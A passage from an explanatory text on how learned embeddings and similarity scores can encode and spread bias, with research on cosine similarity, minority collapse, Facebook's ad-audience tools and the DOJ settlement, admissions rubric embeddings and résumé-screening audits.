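The ratio compares how often x and x′ occur as a positive pair with how often two independent draws would produce them. It is 1 if they pair as often as they would by chance, and 0 if they never pair. It is a valid kernel whose feature map has one entry, p(x|z)√p(z)/p(x), for each original z. Johnson and colleagues show that three popular contrastive training objectives reach their minimum at this ratio, in one case up to a constant factor.

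Suppose the collection has four photographs, one of person P and one of person Q in each of red and blue light. The engineer's alteration recolours a photograph red or blue with probability 1/2 each, so each of the four possible versions has probability 1/4. Red P and blue P can both come from either photograph of P, so they form a positive pair with probability 2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. Their score is (1/8)/(1/4 × 1/4) = 2. Red P and red Q never come from the same original, so their score is 0. The feature map sends red P and blue P to the same vector, (1, 1, 0, 0), so lighting does not affect the comparison.

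Suppose the engineer instead pairs photographs taken in the same light. Red P and red Q then score 2, and red P and blue P score 0. Only the rule for pairing the images has changed. The same choice arises with texts. If an engineer makes altered versions of résumés by deleting dates at random, the training treats a résumé that shows a career break as equivalent to one in which the break is hidden.

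Johnson and colleagues also prove that this kind of training is useful if the pairs suit the task. If the best guess at the answer hardly changes, on average, between the two members of a positive pair, then the leading principal components of the positive-pair kernel give the best representation of their size, meaning the one that minimises the worst-case error of linear predictors. Recolouring suits recognising P, but it would ruin a system that looks for jaundice, because skin colour is the evidence for jaundice. The proof concerns the exact kernel. In tests on artificial data, trained networks recovered its components only approximately, and their accuracy depended on the form of the model and the strength of the alterations.

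### Easy attributes take up more room

Two attributes can matter equally for the training task and still have very unequal effects on distance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks to give two separate answers from 32 yes-or-no inputs. The easy answer copied one input, and the hard one reported whether the number of "yes" values among four others was odd or even. The networks made no errors on either answer when tested on new examples, but the easy attribute explained over 50% of the variance in their last internal layer and the hard one only around 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

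These shares carry over to distances because the average squared distance between two randomly chosen people is twice the total variance. The easy attribute therefore contributes about ten times as much to that average as the hard one. A lender could get the same effect by giving one question on a form ten times the weight of another, but here nobody chose the ratio. Two people who differ only on the hard attribute will get nearly the same distance-based score as an identical pair, even though the network can distinguish them without error.

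The 2025 paper shows how misleading such comparisons can be between whole networks. It used *representational similarity analysis*, which checks whether inputs that lie close together in one network also lie close together in another. A network trained on both tasks looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task and very different from one trained only on the hard task. Some networks trained only on hard tasks even looked more like networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs than like others trained on the same hard tasks. Switching to cosine similarity did not solve the problem, as Lampinen and colleagues had found in 2024.

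Networks learn easy attributes first, and the attributes they learn first continue to take up more of the representation, which partly explains the gap between easy and hard attributes. Training on the hard attribute first narrowed this gap but did not close it. Networks can also compute a hard attribute in more ways, so its influence tends to be spread over many dimensions.

An attribute's frequency also matters. When one attribute was present in 50% of the training examples and an equally difficult one in 10%, the rarer one explained less variance, although the network had learned both perfectly. Some of this gap is expected because fewer pairs of people differ on the rarer attribute. If both attributes separate people by the same distance, their variances are in the ratio 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) to 0.09 (0.1 × 0.9). Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common attributes also explain more variance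 because they effectively receive more training updates and are learned earlier.

Sometimes a harder attribute takes up more of a learned representation than an easier one. In ResNets, a type of image network, shape took up more than colour when each picture showed a single object, although colour was easier to learn. In small networks, some combinations of training settings gave the hard attribute a slightly larger share. An engineer therefore has to measure each attribute's share in each model.

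The imbalance also affects later uses of the representation. When Lampinen and colleagues reduced one network's representation to its two leading principal components, the easy attribute was fully preserved, but accuracy on the hard one fell to chance. It rose above chance only when they kept at least four components. They also trained new classifiers on the representations to predict a label that both attributes predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one.

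Whether to call this a bias is debatable. Lampinen and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that the attributes differ in how a network computes them, and that a network trained on both tasks shares some of its computation with one trained only on the easy task. It is still a mistake to treat an attribute's share of the variance as a measure of its importance.

### Scaling that the predictions do not fix

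Recommender systems often jointly learn a vector for each person and each item, so that the inner product of a person's vector and an item's vector predicts the person's interest in the item. Engineers then commonly use the cosine between two people's vectors to measure how alike the people are. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) prove that this cosine is arbitrary for some of these models.

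Let X be a table with a row for each person and a column for each item. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where the rows of XA are the people's vectors and the rows of B are the items' vectors. Take any diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal, and replace A with AD and B with BD⁻¹. Then

X(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = XADD⁻¹Bᵀ = XABᵀ

Every prediction stays the same, but D multiplies each axis of the people's vectors by its own factor, which changes the angles between the vectors.

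Suppose a job site represents two applicants as (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a job as (2, 1). The predicted fit is 3 for the first applicant and 1 for the second, and the cosine between the applicants is 0. If the site multiplies the applicants' first coordinate by 3 and divides the job's by 3, the predicted fits stay the same, but the cosine between the applicants rises to (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

| Factor on the applicants' first axis | Applicants | Job | Predicted fit | Cosine between applicants |
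|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | (1/3, 1) and (1/3, −1) | (6, 1) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |
| 1 | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (3, 1) and (3, −1) | (2/3, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |

A factor of s gives a cosine of (s² − 1)/(s² + 1), which can take any value between −1 and 1. No amount of data on who got which job could show which row of the table is right, because all three rows give the same predictions.

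Whether a model has this freedom depends on its *regularisation*, the penalty that training adds to keep the numbers small. Steck and colleagues compare two common objectives:

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first objective depends on A and B only through their product, so it has the same value for every row of the table. The second penalises the two sets of vectors separately. In the example, their squared lengths add up to about 39 in the top row, 9 in the middle row and about 21 in the bottom row, so the second objective has a different value for each row. Its solution is unique except for rotations, which leave angles unchanged.

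Under the first objective, the freedom to choose D can produce absurd results. If the vectors have as many entries as there are items, one permitted choice of D makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0, and another makes the cosines between people equal to those between the raw rows of X, as though no learning had taken place. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, and found that even moderate choices of scaling greatly changed which items appeared to belong together.

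One remedy, suggested by Steck and colleagues, is to train on cosine similarity directly. Rescaling an axis then changes the quantity that training optimises, so the scale is no longer arbitrary. Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues (2026) support this remedy in *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*. They study a broad family of contrastive objectives that limit vectors to length 1, and prove that in an idealised model with enough dimensions, the cosines between the average vectors of different classes have a single optimal set of values.

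The criticism therefore applies mainly to systems that train on one similarity and then report another. Steck and colleagues prove their result only for linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar problems because different layers often have different penalties. A unique cosine can still be a poor measure of likeness, and they leave open whether the solution to the second objective gives the best one.

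### Rare classes can merge

Other embeddings come from networks trained to sort examples into classes, such as résumés into occupations. If all K classes are equally common and training continues long enough, the training examples of each class converge on a single point, and the cosine between any two classes' points approaches −1/(K − 1). Researchers call this *neural collapse*. With ten occupations, every pair would have a cosine of about −0.11, so nurses would be as far from midwives as from welders, and all differences between individual nurses would disappear. This result describes training examples, but *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (Hong and Ling, 2023) cites experiments on standard image collections in which new examples did not collapse this way.

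If some classes are much rarer than others, the rare ones can merge. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, predicted this effect from a simplified model, confirmed it in real image networks and named it *minority collapse*. Training minimises the average error over all examples, so common classes dominate it. Regularisation limits how long the network's vectors can be, and using that length to separate the common classes reduces the average most. Once the imbalance is large enough, the network's vectors for recognising the rare classes coincide, so for any input, it gives them all equal probability.

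"Minority" here means a class with few training examples. An ethnic minority is affected in this way only if the training classes separate its members from other people. For example, if résumés from midwives and welders are rare in the training data, the network may confuse the two occupations, whoever the applicants are.

The theorem that Fang and colleagues prove applies as the ratio between common and rare classes tends to infinity, for the standard *cross-entropy* objective and a model that can place each example's vector freely. Hong and Ling found the exact threshold for a similar model. With k_A common classes, k_B rare classes and n_B examples in each rare class, the rare classes merge once the ratio r of class sizes satisfies

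r ≥ (1/k_A) × (1/(λ√n_B) − k_B)

where λ again sets the strength of the penalty. For five common and five rare classes, 100 examples in each rare class and λ = 0.005, the threshold is (20 − 5)/5 = 3. Hong and Ling trained an image network under these conditions, and the rare classes merged at about the predicted point. A class can thus disappear even though it is a third as common as the others.

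But that penalty was heavy. In other experiments, Hong and Ling used values that correspond to a λ of about 0.00003, for which the same formula gives a threshold of roughly 630. They also prove that the distortion fades as all classes grow in proportion, provided that λ starts low enough and falls in proportion to the total number of examples. In real networks, all classes, including the common ones, merged earlier than the theory predicted.

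These results concern classifiers, but Nguyen and colleagues prove that minority collapse also occurs in contrastive learning, where similarity scores are the intended output. They consider one common class and several equally rare ones. With the widely used *InfoNCE* objective, the rare classes' vectors are certain to merge if the common class makes up at least 92.92% of the data, or 94.38% if the contrasting examples always come from other classes. The proof again assumes that the network can place vectors freely and that training reaches the optimum.

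Merging can start below these levels. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network on 2,700 images from one class, 90% of the total, and 150 from each of two others. The cosine between the two rare classes was at least 0.9999, and the cosine between either of them and the common class was almost exactly −1. With shares of 50%, 25% and 25%, the two smaller classes did not merge. Their cosine was about −0.05 or −0.21, depending on how the contrasting examples were drawn, compared with the −0.5 that equal shares would have given.

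An engineer can undo this kind of merging, because the original records still differ. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* that it is enough to average the training loss within each class and then across classes, which is the same as weighting each example by 1/n, where n is the size of its class. At the optimum, every pair of the K classes then has a cosine of −1/(K − 1), however unequal their sizes. They prove a similar result for contrastive objectives with the same kind of weighting.

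The remedy requires at least one example from every class, because the recognition vectors of classes without examples still coincide. The proof also applies only to the training data. A network can separate five midwives' résumés from everyone else's by memorising those five, and then fail to recognise a sixth midwife's.

### Vectors crowded into one direction

Cosine similarity can also fail when all the vectors point in nearly the same direction. The vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1) have a cosine of −1. Adding 10 to the first entry of both raises the cosine to (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) ≈ 0.98, although the difference between the vectors hasn't changed. Some language models produce vectors like this. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.996 between two randomly chosen sentences for GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI. At a match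 threshold of 0.9, almost any two texts would count as alike.

High cosines would do little harm if they still ranked pairs correctly. Parupudi tested this with 19 embedding models, 19 similarity formulas and seven collections of sentence pairs with reference labels for similarity. Nine of the models were crowded, with a single coordinate holding more than 1% of the variance. In GPT-2 one coordinate held 41%. On the ten well-spread models, the rank correlation between cosine similarity and the reference labels averaged 0.602, and the best alternative formula improved it by only 0.001. On the crowded models the correlation was 0.324, and the best alternative added 0.055. The helpful formulas limit the influence of any one large coordinate, for example by comparing the order of the entries instead of their sizes.

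To test whether crowding was the cause, Parupudi removed the ten directions with the most variance from each model. On the crowded models, the correlation for cosine rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the other formulas' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank that advantage by only 10%. On the well-spread models, removing the highest-variance directions made cosine slightly worse because those directions carried useful information.

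Training on cosine usually spreads the vectors out, but not always. E5-Mistral was still crowded after such training, while multilingual BERT was well spread without it. An engineer who has fixed the scaling problem by training on cosine therefore still needs to check for crowding. Most of the models commonly used for comparing texts passed this check. The risk is greater when someone avoids the extra training by taking vectors straight from a general language model. Parupudi's tests used short, mostly English texts, so longer documents such as résumés could behave differently.

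Crowding also affects attempts to measure bias. The *Word Embedding Association Test* (WEAT) takes two sets of names, such as those common among European Americans and African Americans, and compares how much closer each set is to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, by cosine similarity. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, ran ten such tests on seven models, before and after *whitening* the vectors. Whitening subtracts the average vector and rescales the space so that every direction has the same variance. It changed whether the result was statistically significant in over 30% of the 70 cases. Some measured associations grew and others shrank, so crowding can hide a bias as well as exaggerate one.

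A changed result does not prove that the original was wrong. The straight-line distance between whitened vectors is the Mahalanobis distance, so whitening is another choice of weights. It gives the directions with the least variance as much influence as those with the most. Ono and colleagues support whitening by showing that whitened vectors did better on standard tests of word and sentence similarity, particularly for the most crowded models. The case for whitening is therefore strong for GPT-2 but weaker for a well-spread model, where Parupudi found that the leading directions carry information about meaning.

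## Does leaving out protected attributes remove the bias?

Whitening changes a representation after training. A simpler remedy is to leave race, sex and other protected attributes out of the data from the start. Computer scientists call this *fairness through unawareness*.

There is a good case for leaving out protected attributes. If a lender's system never receives an applicant's sex, a man and a woman whose other records match get the same score, for the same reason that A and D did when nobody asked about rent. An inspector can check compliance by reading the list of attributes, and the lender doesn't need to collect sensitive facts.

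Leaving out protected attributes can also simplify a legal defence. Zang's *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity* explains two kinds of claim under US civil rights law. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. *Disparate impact* means burdening one group disproportionately, whatever the intention, when no business need justifies it or a less discriminatory method would meet that need. A lender that never uses sex as an attribute can cite that fact against a claim of disparate treatment, but a claim of disparate impact depends on outcomes.

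The promise of equal scores covers only men and women whose other records match. Usually they don't.

### How weak proxies add up

A hypothetical social network has equal numbers of women and men and records only whether each user follows each of three pages. 70% of women and 30% of men follow each page, and within each gender the three choices are independent. Guessing a user's gender from one page is right 70% of the time, and guessing from all three is right more often.

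| Pages followed | Share of women | Share of men | Chance that the user is a woman | Average matches with a random woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.3% | 2.7% | 92.7% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 44.1% | 18.9% | 70.0% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 18.9% | 44.1% | 30.0% | 1.3 |
| 0 | 2.7% | 34.3% | 7.3% | 0.9 |

The chance in the fourth column is the share of women divided by the sum of the two shares. Guessing "woman" for everybody who follows at least two pages is right 78% of the time. This rises to 92% with 11 such pages and 98% with 25. Real proxies overlap, so each new one adds less accuracy than it does here.

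A similarity score can reproduce the gender skew even if nobody tries to guess gender. Suppose an advertiser uploads a list of female customers, and the network scores each user by the number of the three answers they share with each customer, averaged over the list. A user who follows all three pages gets the highest possible score, 3 × 0.7 = 2.1. If the network shows the advertisement only to users with that score, 93% of the audience are women.

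### Facebook's two audience tools

Facebook, now called Meta, tried leaving attributes out on a far larger scale. Its *Lookalike Audiences* tool helped advertisers reach people who resembled their existing customers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's complaint, *United States of America v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2022), an advertiser supplies a *source audience*, for example by uploading customers' email addresses, and Facebook matches these with its users. A machine-learning algorithm then looks for other users with similar demographics, interests and behaviour.

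In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook for letting advertisers exclude protected groups from seeing housing ads. The parties settled in March 2019, and Facebook built a modified tool, *Special Ad Audiences*, for housing, employment and credit. Its algorithm did not consider age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, interests or zip code. Race is not on this list, and Zang notes that Facebook does not ask users to state it.

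The original tool remained available for other ads, so researchers could give both tools the same source list. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that “Don’t See Color”*, built seven lists of 10,000 New York voters whose share of men ranged from 0 to 100%. They ran each list through both tools to create two audiences, each the smallest size Facebook allowed (1% of the US population, or about 2.3 million people). They showed every audience the same ad, a plain invitation to search the web with Google, because an ad's content affects whom Facebook shows it to. Facebook then reported the gender and age of the people reached.

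With the all-female list, the Lookalike ad's audience was 96.1% women and the Special Ad version's was 91.2%. (The paper's results section gives the Lookalike figure as over 97%.) With the all-male list, the audiences were over 99% men for Lookalike and over 95% for Special Ad. For some lists, the difference between the tools was not statistically significant. Sapiezynski and colleagues also sent a job ad to a Special Ad Audience built from random phone numbers, and 46% of the people it reached were women. Against that rough baseline, leaving out gender and the other attributes reduced the skew from the all-female list by only about a tenth.

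Age followed the same pattern. Sapiezynski and colleagues made six lists of voters, each from one age group, and both tools largely reproduced the age of the list. The tools differed most for the list of voters aged 65 and over, where the Special Ad Audience was up to six years younger on average than the Lookalike audience.

Facebook does not report the race or politics of the people it reaches, so Sapiezynski and colleagues measured overlaps instead. They took a source list of 10,000 Black voters in North Carolina and separate reference lists of 900,000 Black and 900,000 white voters. Facebook's planning tool estimates how many people an ad could reach each day, and it allows an advertiser to exclude a list. In one example, the tool estimated 81,000 reachable people on the white reference list. Excluding that list from an audience lowered the audience's estimated reach from 397,000 to 360,000.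 The audience therefore contained about 37,000 of the 81,000, or 46%. The same procedure with other source lists gave these overlaps:

| Source list | Reference lists | Overlap with Lookalike audience | Overlap with Special Ad Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Black; white | 61.0%; 16.0% | 62.3%; 12.3% |
| White voters | Black; white | 16.9%; 42.0% | 10.4%; 35.8% |
| Democrats | Democratic; Republican | 51.6%; 31.8% | 42.2%; 25.8% |
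| Republicans | Democratic; Republican | 28.1%; 50.0% | 25.0%; 47.0% |

On race, the modified tool did no better than the original. When Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the test with other random source lists, the two tools did not differ significantly for white lists, and the modified tool's Special Ad Audiences were slightly more skewed for Black lists. They describe the modified tool as somewhat less skewed on politics, but their figures support this only weakly. The gap between the two overlaps shrank from 19.8 to 16.4 percentage points for the Democrats' list but stayed at about 22 points for the Republicans' list. Even for the Democrats' list, the audience under either tool contained 1.6 times as large a share of the Democratic list as of the Republican list.

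These overlaps cover only North Carolina voters whose race or party was on record, and most members of each audience were not on those lists. They are good evidence of a skew but do not show the make-up of the whole audience.

Sapiezynski and colleagues also simulated an employer looking for people similar to its current staff. They generated 12 million possible email addresses for Facebook staff, of which Facebook matched about 11,000 to users, and built a Special Ad Audience from those. Men made up 88% of the people reached by a generic job ad, compared with 54% for the audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48%, compared with 15% for the random audience. Facebook reported that 63% of its staff were men, so the audience was more male than the workforce it was meant to resemble. This was a single test with one employer.

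Some of the skew arises after the similarity tool has built the audience, because another algorithm decides who in that audience sees each ad. When two job ads were targeted at the same Special Ad Audience, men made up 28% of the people who saw the ad for supermarket jobs and 66% of those who saw the ad for jobs in artificial intelligence. Sapiezynski and colleagues kept this effect roughly constant by comparing the two tools with the same neutral ad.

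Zang retested both tools in January 2020 and January 2021. Their audiences still leaned towards whichever race dominated the source list, and more strongly when the list consisted of people with racially stereotypical names or zip codes. The modified tool did not use zip codes, so those people presumably differed in other ways that Facebook had recorded.

### What happened to Special Ad Audiences

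The Department of Justice sued Meta in June 2022. According to its complaint, Facebook employees had acknowledged in 2018 that removing protected characteristics from the inputs would not be enough, because the algorithm would still skew ad delivery. Meta settled the same day, so no court tried the allegations. The terms, listed in the department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, included ending Special Ad Audiences for housing by 31 December 2022 and paying a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum.

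Meta also dropped Special Ad Audiences for employment and credit ads. Its announcement, *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness* (Austin, 2022), described the tool as "an early way to address concerns". Advertisers could no longer create these audiences in Meta's ad manager from 25 August 2022, and Meta paused the remaining ones from 12 October (Cormican, 2022, *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*). Meta still bars lookalike audiences for housing, employment and financial ads, according to its *Special Ad Categories* (2026).

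Meta's next attempt, the *Variance Reduction System*, measures protected attributes instead of ignoring them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and zip code. While an ad runs, the system compares the gender and race makeup of the people seeing it with that of the people eligible to see it, and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to close the gap. If men should receive 50% of an ad's showings but receive 40%, the "variance" is 10%.

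In paired tests, Imana and colleagues found that the system reduced this variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. They also found that an alternative that split the advertiser's budget reached more people in every group at a lower cost. The higher cost therefore came from Meta's design and is not inherent in using protected attributes.

### Applications without a gender field

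Facebook's algorithm is secret, so outsiders can see that a skew persists but not exactly how. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied a system whose parts they controlled in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*. They took 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy and used OpenAI's larger text-embedding model to turn the résumés, essays, letters of recommendation and transcripts into embeddings. They left out gender and other explicit demographic fields, which an admissions model probably could not lawfully use.

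A simple linear model could still predict applicants' gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%. This means that if you pick one man and one woman at random, the model rates the man as more likely to be male 99.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result is unsurprising because names and pronouns appear throughout the documents.

To test whether this does any harm, Isley and colleagues added a known bias to the labels. They treated the admissions office's real scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as the truth. They then raised each man's score and lowered each woman's by a random amount that averaged b points, with b between 0 and 2.5, and trained models on the altered scores. The experiment shows how biased labels affect models, but it is not evidence that the programme's own decisions were biased.

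### How biased labels get through

Write Y for the true score, B for the injected error and r for an applicant's representation. The best prediction of the altered score from r is

E[Y + B | r] = E[Y | r] + E[B | r]

where E[· | r] means the average over applicants with representation r. The error B averages +b for men and −b for women, and depends on nothing else about the applicant. If π(r) is the probability that an applicant with representation r is male, then

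E[B | r] = bπ(r) − b(1 − π(r)) = 2bπ(r) − b

The prediction therefore rises with the probability that the applicant is male, even though the data have no gender column.

Isley and colleagues measure a model's bias by rewriting each application in a male and a female version, with names, pronouns and similar cues changed, and averaging the difference between the two predictions. Their first main result follows from the formula above:

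bias = (bias of a model trained on the true scores) + 2b × (average change in π between versions)

If the representation contains no information about gender, π doesn't change and the last term is zero. In these data, π changed by 0.912 on average, so the model reproduced nearly all of the injected bias. The model trained on the true scores had a bias of −0.67, slightly against men. With b = 1, the formula gives 2 × 0.912 − 0.67 ≈ 1.15 points in favour of men.

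The measured biases matched the formula closely. When the models admitted the top 20% of applicants, the share of women fell sharply as b grew and was close to zero at b = 2.5. The true scores of the admitted class fell too, because less qualified men replaced better qualified women.

The formula also implies that the rewriting test can miss a biased label. At b ≈ 0.37 the two terms cancel, so the test gives zero even though the labels put women about 0.7 points behind. Real prejudice is also less uniform than injected prejudice. For example, an examiner who marks down mothers more than other women violates the assumption that B depends only on gender, although Isley and colleagues expect the general lesson to hold.

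### When accurate labels still produce bias

The bias of −0.67 needs a different explanation, because that model learned from scores with no injected error. Isley and colleagues' second result covers linear predictors:

bias = s · α

Here s is the average change in the representation when an application goes from the female to the male version, α is the list of the predictor's weights on the representation's entries, and the dot is an inner product. Bias appears whenever entries that shift with gender also have weight in the prediction. They can have weight because they stand in for something missing from the representation, an effect statisticians call *omitted-variable bias*.

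In an invented example, an admissions office gives 5 points for public service, which 60% of female and 40% of male applicants have done. The labels are accurate, but the representation omits public service. Its only entry is 1 for male pronouns and 0 for female pronouns. The best prediction is then the group average, 2 points for men and 3 for women, so the entry's weight is α = −1. Changing an application's pronouns from female to male changes the entry by s = 1 and lowers the predicted score by one point, whether or not the applicant has done public service. If the office adds public service to the representation, the best weight on the pronouns is zero and the bias disappears.

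Something similar seems to have happened with the real applications. When Isley and colleagues added detailed facts about academic records, work and references to the embeddings, the bias against men almost vanished, although the embeddings still encoded gender. The embeddings had probably captured some of these facts poorly, and gender had served as a proxy for them.

Isley and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Missing job-relevant attributes that correlate with gender could have produced this penalty, as could prejudice in the company's past hiring, which is the usual explanation. The repair depends on the cause, because correcting the labels would not supply missing attributes, which can produce the penalty even when the labels are accurate.

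### Removing gender, or choosing what to keep

*Orthogonalisation*, one of a wider family of erasure methods, alters the representation until it is independent of gender. Any decision based only on that representation must also be independent of gender, so if 60% of applicants are women, 60% of those admitted will be women on average. That penalises women if they are the better qualified group. Isley and colleagues therefore ruled the method out on theoretical grounds and did not test it.

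*Redaction* removes the cues before the software computes the embeddings, for example by replacing "he" with "they". Redacted applications always pass the rewriting test, because their male and female versions are identical. But a model could still predict gender from the redacted text with an AUC of 81.2%. This means π(r), the probability that a redacted file is a man's, differed between applicants, and the term 2bπ(r) still affected their scores. With b = 1, this term gives an applicant whose file has an 80% chance of being a man's 1.2 points more than one whose file has a 20% chance.

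*Marginalisation* scores both the male and the female version of each application and takes a weighted average. It also passes the rewriting test by construction, but it cancels the slight advantage that women had in the original model. That advantage had partly made up for information the embeddings lacked. The marginalised models admitted substantially fewer women, and a less academically prepared class, than the method Isley and colleagues prefer.

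For that method, *rubric embeddings*, Isley and colleagues worked with the admissions staff to list 396 criteria that should count: 335 on academic record, 39 on letters of recommendation, 14 on essays and 8 on work history. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored every application on each criterion, and the predictor used only those scores. Its bias in the rewriting test was close to zero. At every level of injected bias, it admitted the most gender-balanced class, which also had the highest true scores.

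The models that used the full embeddings predicted the altered scores better, while the rubric model predicted the true scores better. A real developer has only the possibly biased labels, and choosing the model with the lowest error on those labels would have meant choosing a full-embedding model over the more accurate rubric model.

The test favoured the rubric in some ways. The same admissions office helped to write the criteria and awarded the scores that counted as true, so a close match is unsurprising. The classes chosen with the rubric also had better grades and test scores, but grades make up much of the rubric. The injected bias concerned only gender, and the data came from one programme in one year.

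### Who writes the rubric?

A rubric returns the choice of attributes to people, in this case the researchers and the admissions staff. Isley and colleagues read the evaluation guidelines, watched staff at work and joined committee discussions, which they say can also prompt an institution to debate what ought to count. The process they describe did not involve applicants, whereas Elstner and Potthast would begin by asking the people the system describes.

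The model sets the weights, so the 335 academic criteria don't necessarily outweigh the 8 on work, but a quality with no criterion gets no weight. The essay criteria cover qualities such as grammar, clarity and relevance to the question, so an applicant who writes that her grades fell while she was nursing a parent may get credit for her writing but not for the explanation.

A listed criterion can also carry bias. If referees praise men more warmly than equally able women, a score for strength of endorsement will accurately reflect that difference. The rewriting test would not detect this, because a lukewarm letter stays lukewarm when its pronouns are changed. Biased labels can also distort the weights. Isley and colleagues give an example in which more women than men have done public service, so a model trained on labels biased against women may learn to give it too little weight. In their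 data, the share of women admitted stayed stable even under heavy label bias, but a rubric with many strong proxies could do worse.

Leaving out group membership can be a mistake. Some medical risks differ between groups, so a rubric that excludes group membership may make predictions worse for patients in those groups. Excluding it also rules out affirmative action, which some institutions may want to practise and others may be forbidden to.

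### Containing information and using it

An AUC of 99.6% shows that a representation contains gender information, but not that a score uses it harmfully. The model with both embeddings and rubric scores had all the gender information in the embeddings, yet its bias in the rewriting test was close to zero when it was trained on the true scores. An orthogonalised representation, which contains no gender information, can still lead to unfair decisions if it forces equal admission rates on groups that differ in qualifications.

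Whether a use is harmful also depends on what is being advertised. An audience that is 91% women may suit a shop selling maternity clothes, but if a job advertisement goes to the same audience, most of the men who might have applied won't hear about it. The 2019 settlement reflected this by restricting the tool only for housing, employment and credit.

Checking for either problem requires data on the protected attribute. Isley and colleagues needed applicants' self-reported gender to measure how much information about gender the embeddings contained, and Meta had to estimate users' race before it could compare the users eligible to see a housing ad with those who saw it. A lender that deletes sex from its files can no longer check whether its scores still depend on it, but it could instead keep the attribute in a separate file that only its testers use.

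## What do tests on résumés and faces show?

Researchers who test a hiring system rarely know the race or sex of its applicants, so they often take copies of the same résumé, add names that suggest different races or sexes, and compare the outcomes. Because the copies are otherwise identical, any systematic difference must come from the names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, credit the method to the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. In their 2004 paper, résumés with names common among white Americans received 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans.

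### Ranking résumés against a job description

Many matching systems rank résumés by the cosine similarity between each résumé's embedding and the job description's. A recruiter reads only the top of the list, so small differences in score can matter. Suppose the recruiter reads five résumés, and the fifth and sixth score 0.8312 and 0.8309. A name that lowers the fifth score by 0.0005 takes that applicant off the shortlist. The same change would probably not affect an applicant in fortieth place.

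Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models on 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They gave each résumé 80 first names, 20 typical of each of four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Before adding names, they checked that résumés scored higher against job descriptions from their own occupation than against those from other occupations, so the scores tracked something relevant.

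They then took the top 10% of résumés for each job description and tested whether the groups' shares differed by more than chance would explain. Each combination of model and occupation made one test, 27 in all. White-associated names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. (8.6% is not a whole number of 27 tests. The figures would fit 69 and 7 out of 81, as if each test had been run at three cut-offs.) Comparing the four groups in pairs showed where the gap was widest:

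| Names compared | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men; Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White women; Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women; Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White women; white men | 25.9% | 18.5% | 55.6% |

Women's names did better than men's in 51.9% of Wilson and Caliskan's tests and worse in 11.1%, according to Pin (2026), a company that sells recruiting software. Wilson and Caliskan originally reported these figures the other way round, and many later accounts repeat the original version, including a summary published by Brookings, an American think tank. Pin cites an erratum from August 2026, according to which a bug in the code had reversed every gender-only result. Pin adds that the race results and the paired comparisons stand, and that a team in Salzburg replicated them.

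The corrected direction fits the table better than an overall preference for men would, because women's names beat men's more often than the reverse among both Black and white names. The correction also undermines part of the original explanation, that the models treat both whiteness and masculinity as the default.

### Familiar names and short résumés

The race result depends on which names Wilson and Caliskan chose. In the main test, the white-associated names were several times as common in written text as the Black-associated ones, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When they used equally common names, the result reversed. Black-associated names did better in 51.9% of tests and white-associated names in 22.2%.

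The models may therefore respond partly to how familiar a name is. An engineer looking for the cause needs to know this, but an applicant with an unfamiliar name loses the place either way. If names typical of Black Americans are rarer in text because fewer people have them, rarity acts as a proxy for race. The population-based names come closer to what real applicants would experience, while the matched names test whether race matters once familiarity is equal, so neither set is neutral.

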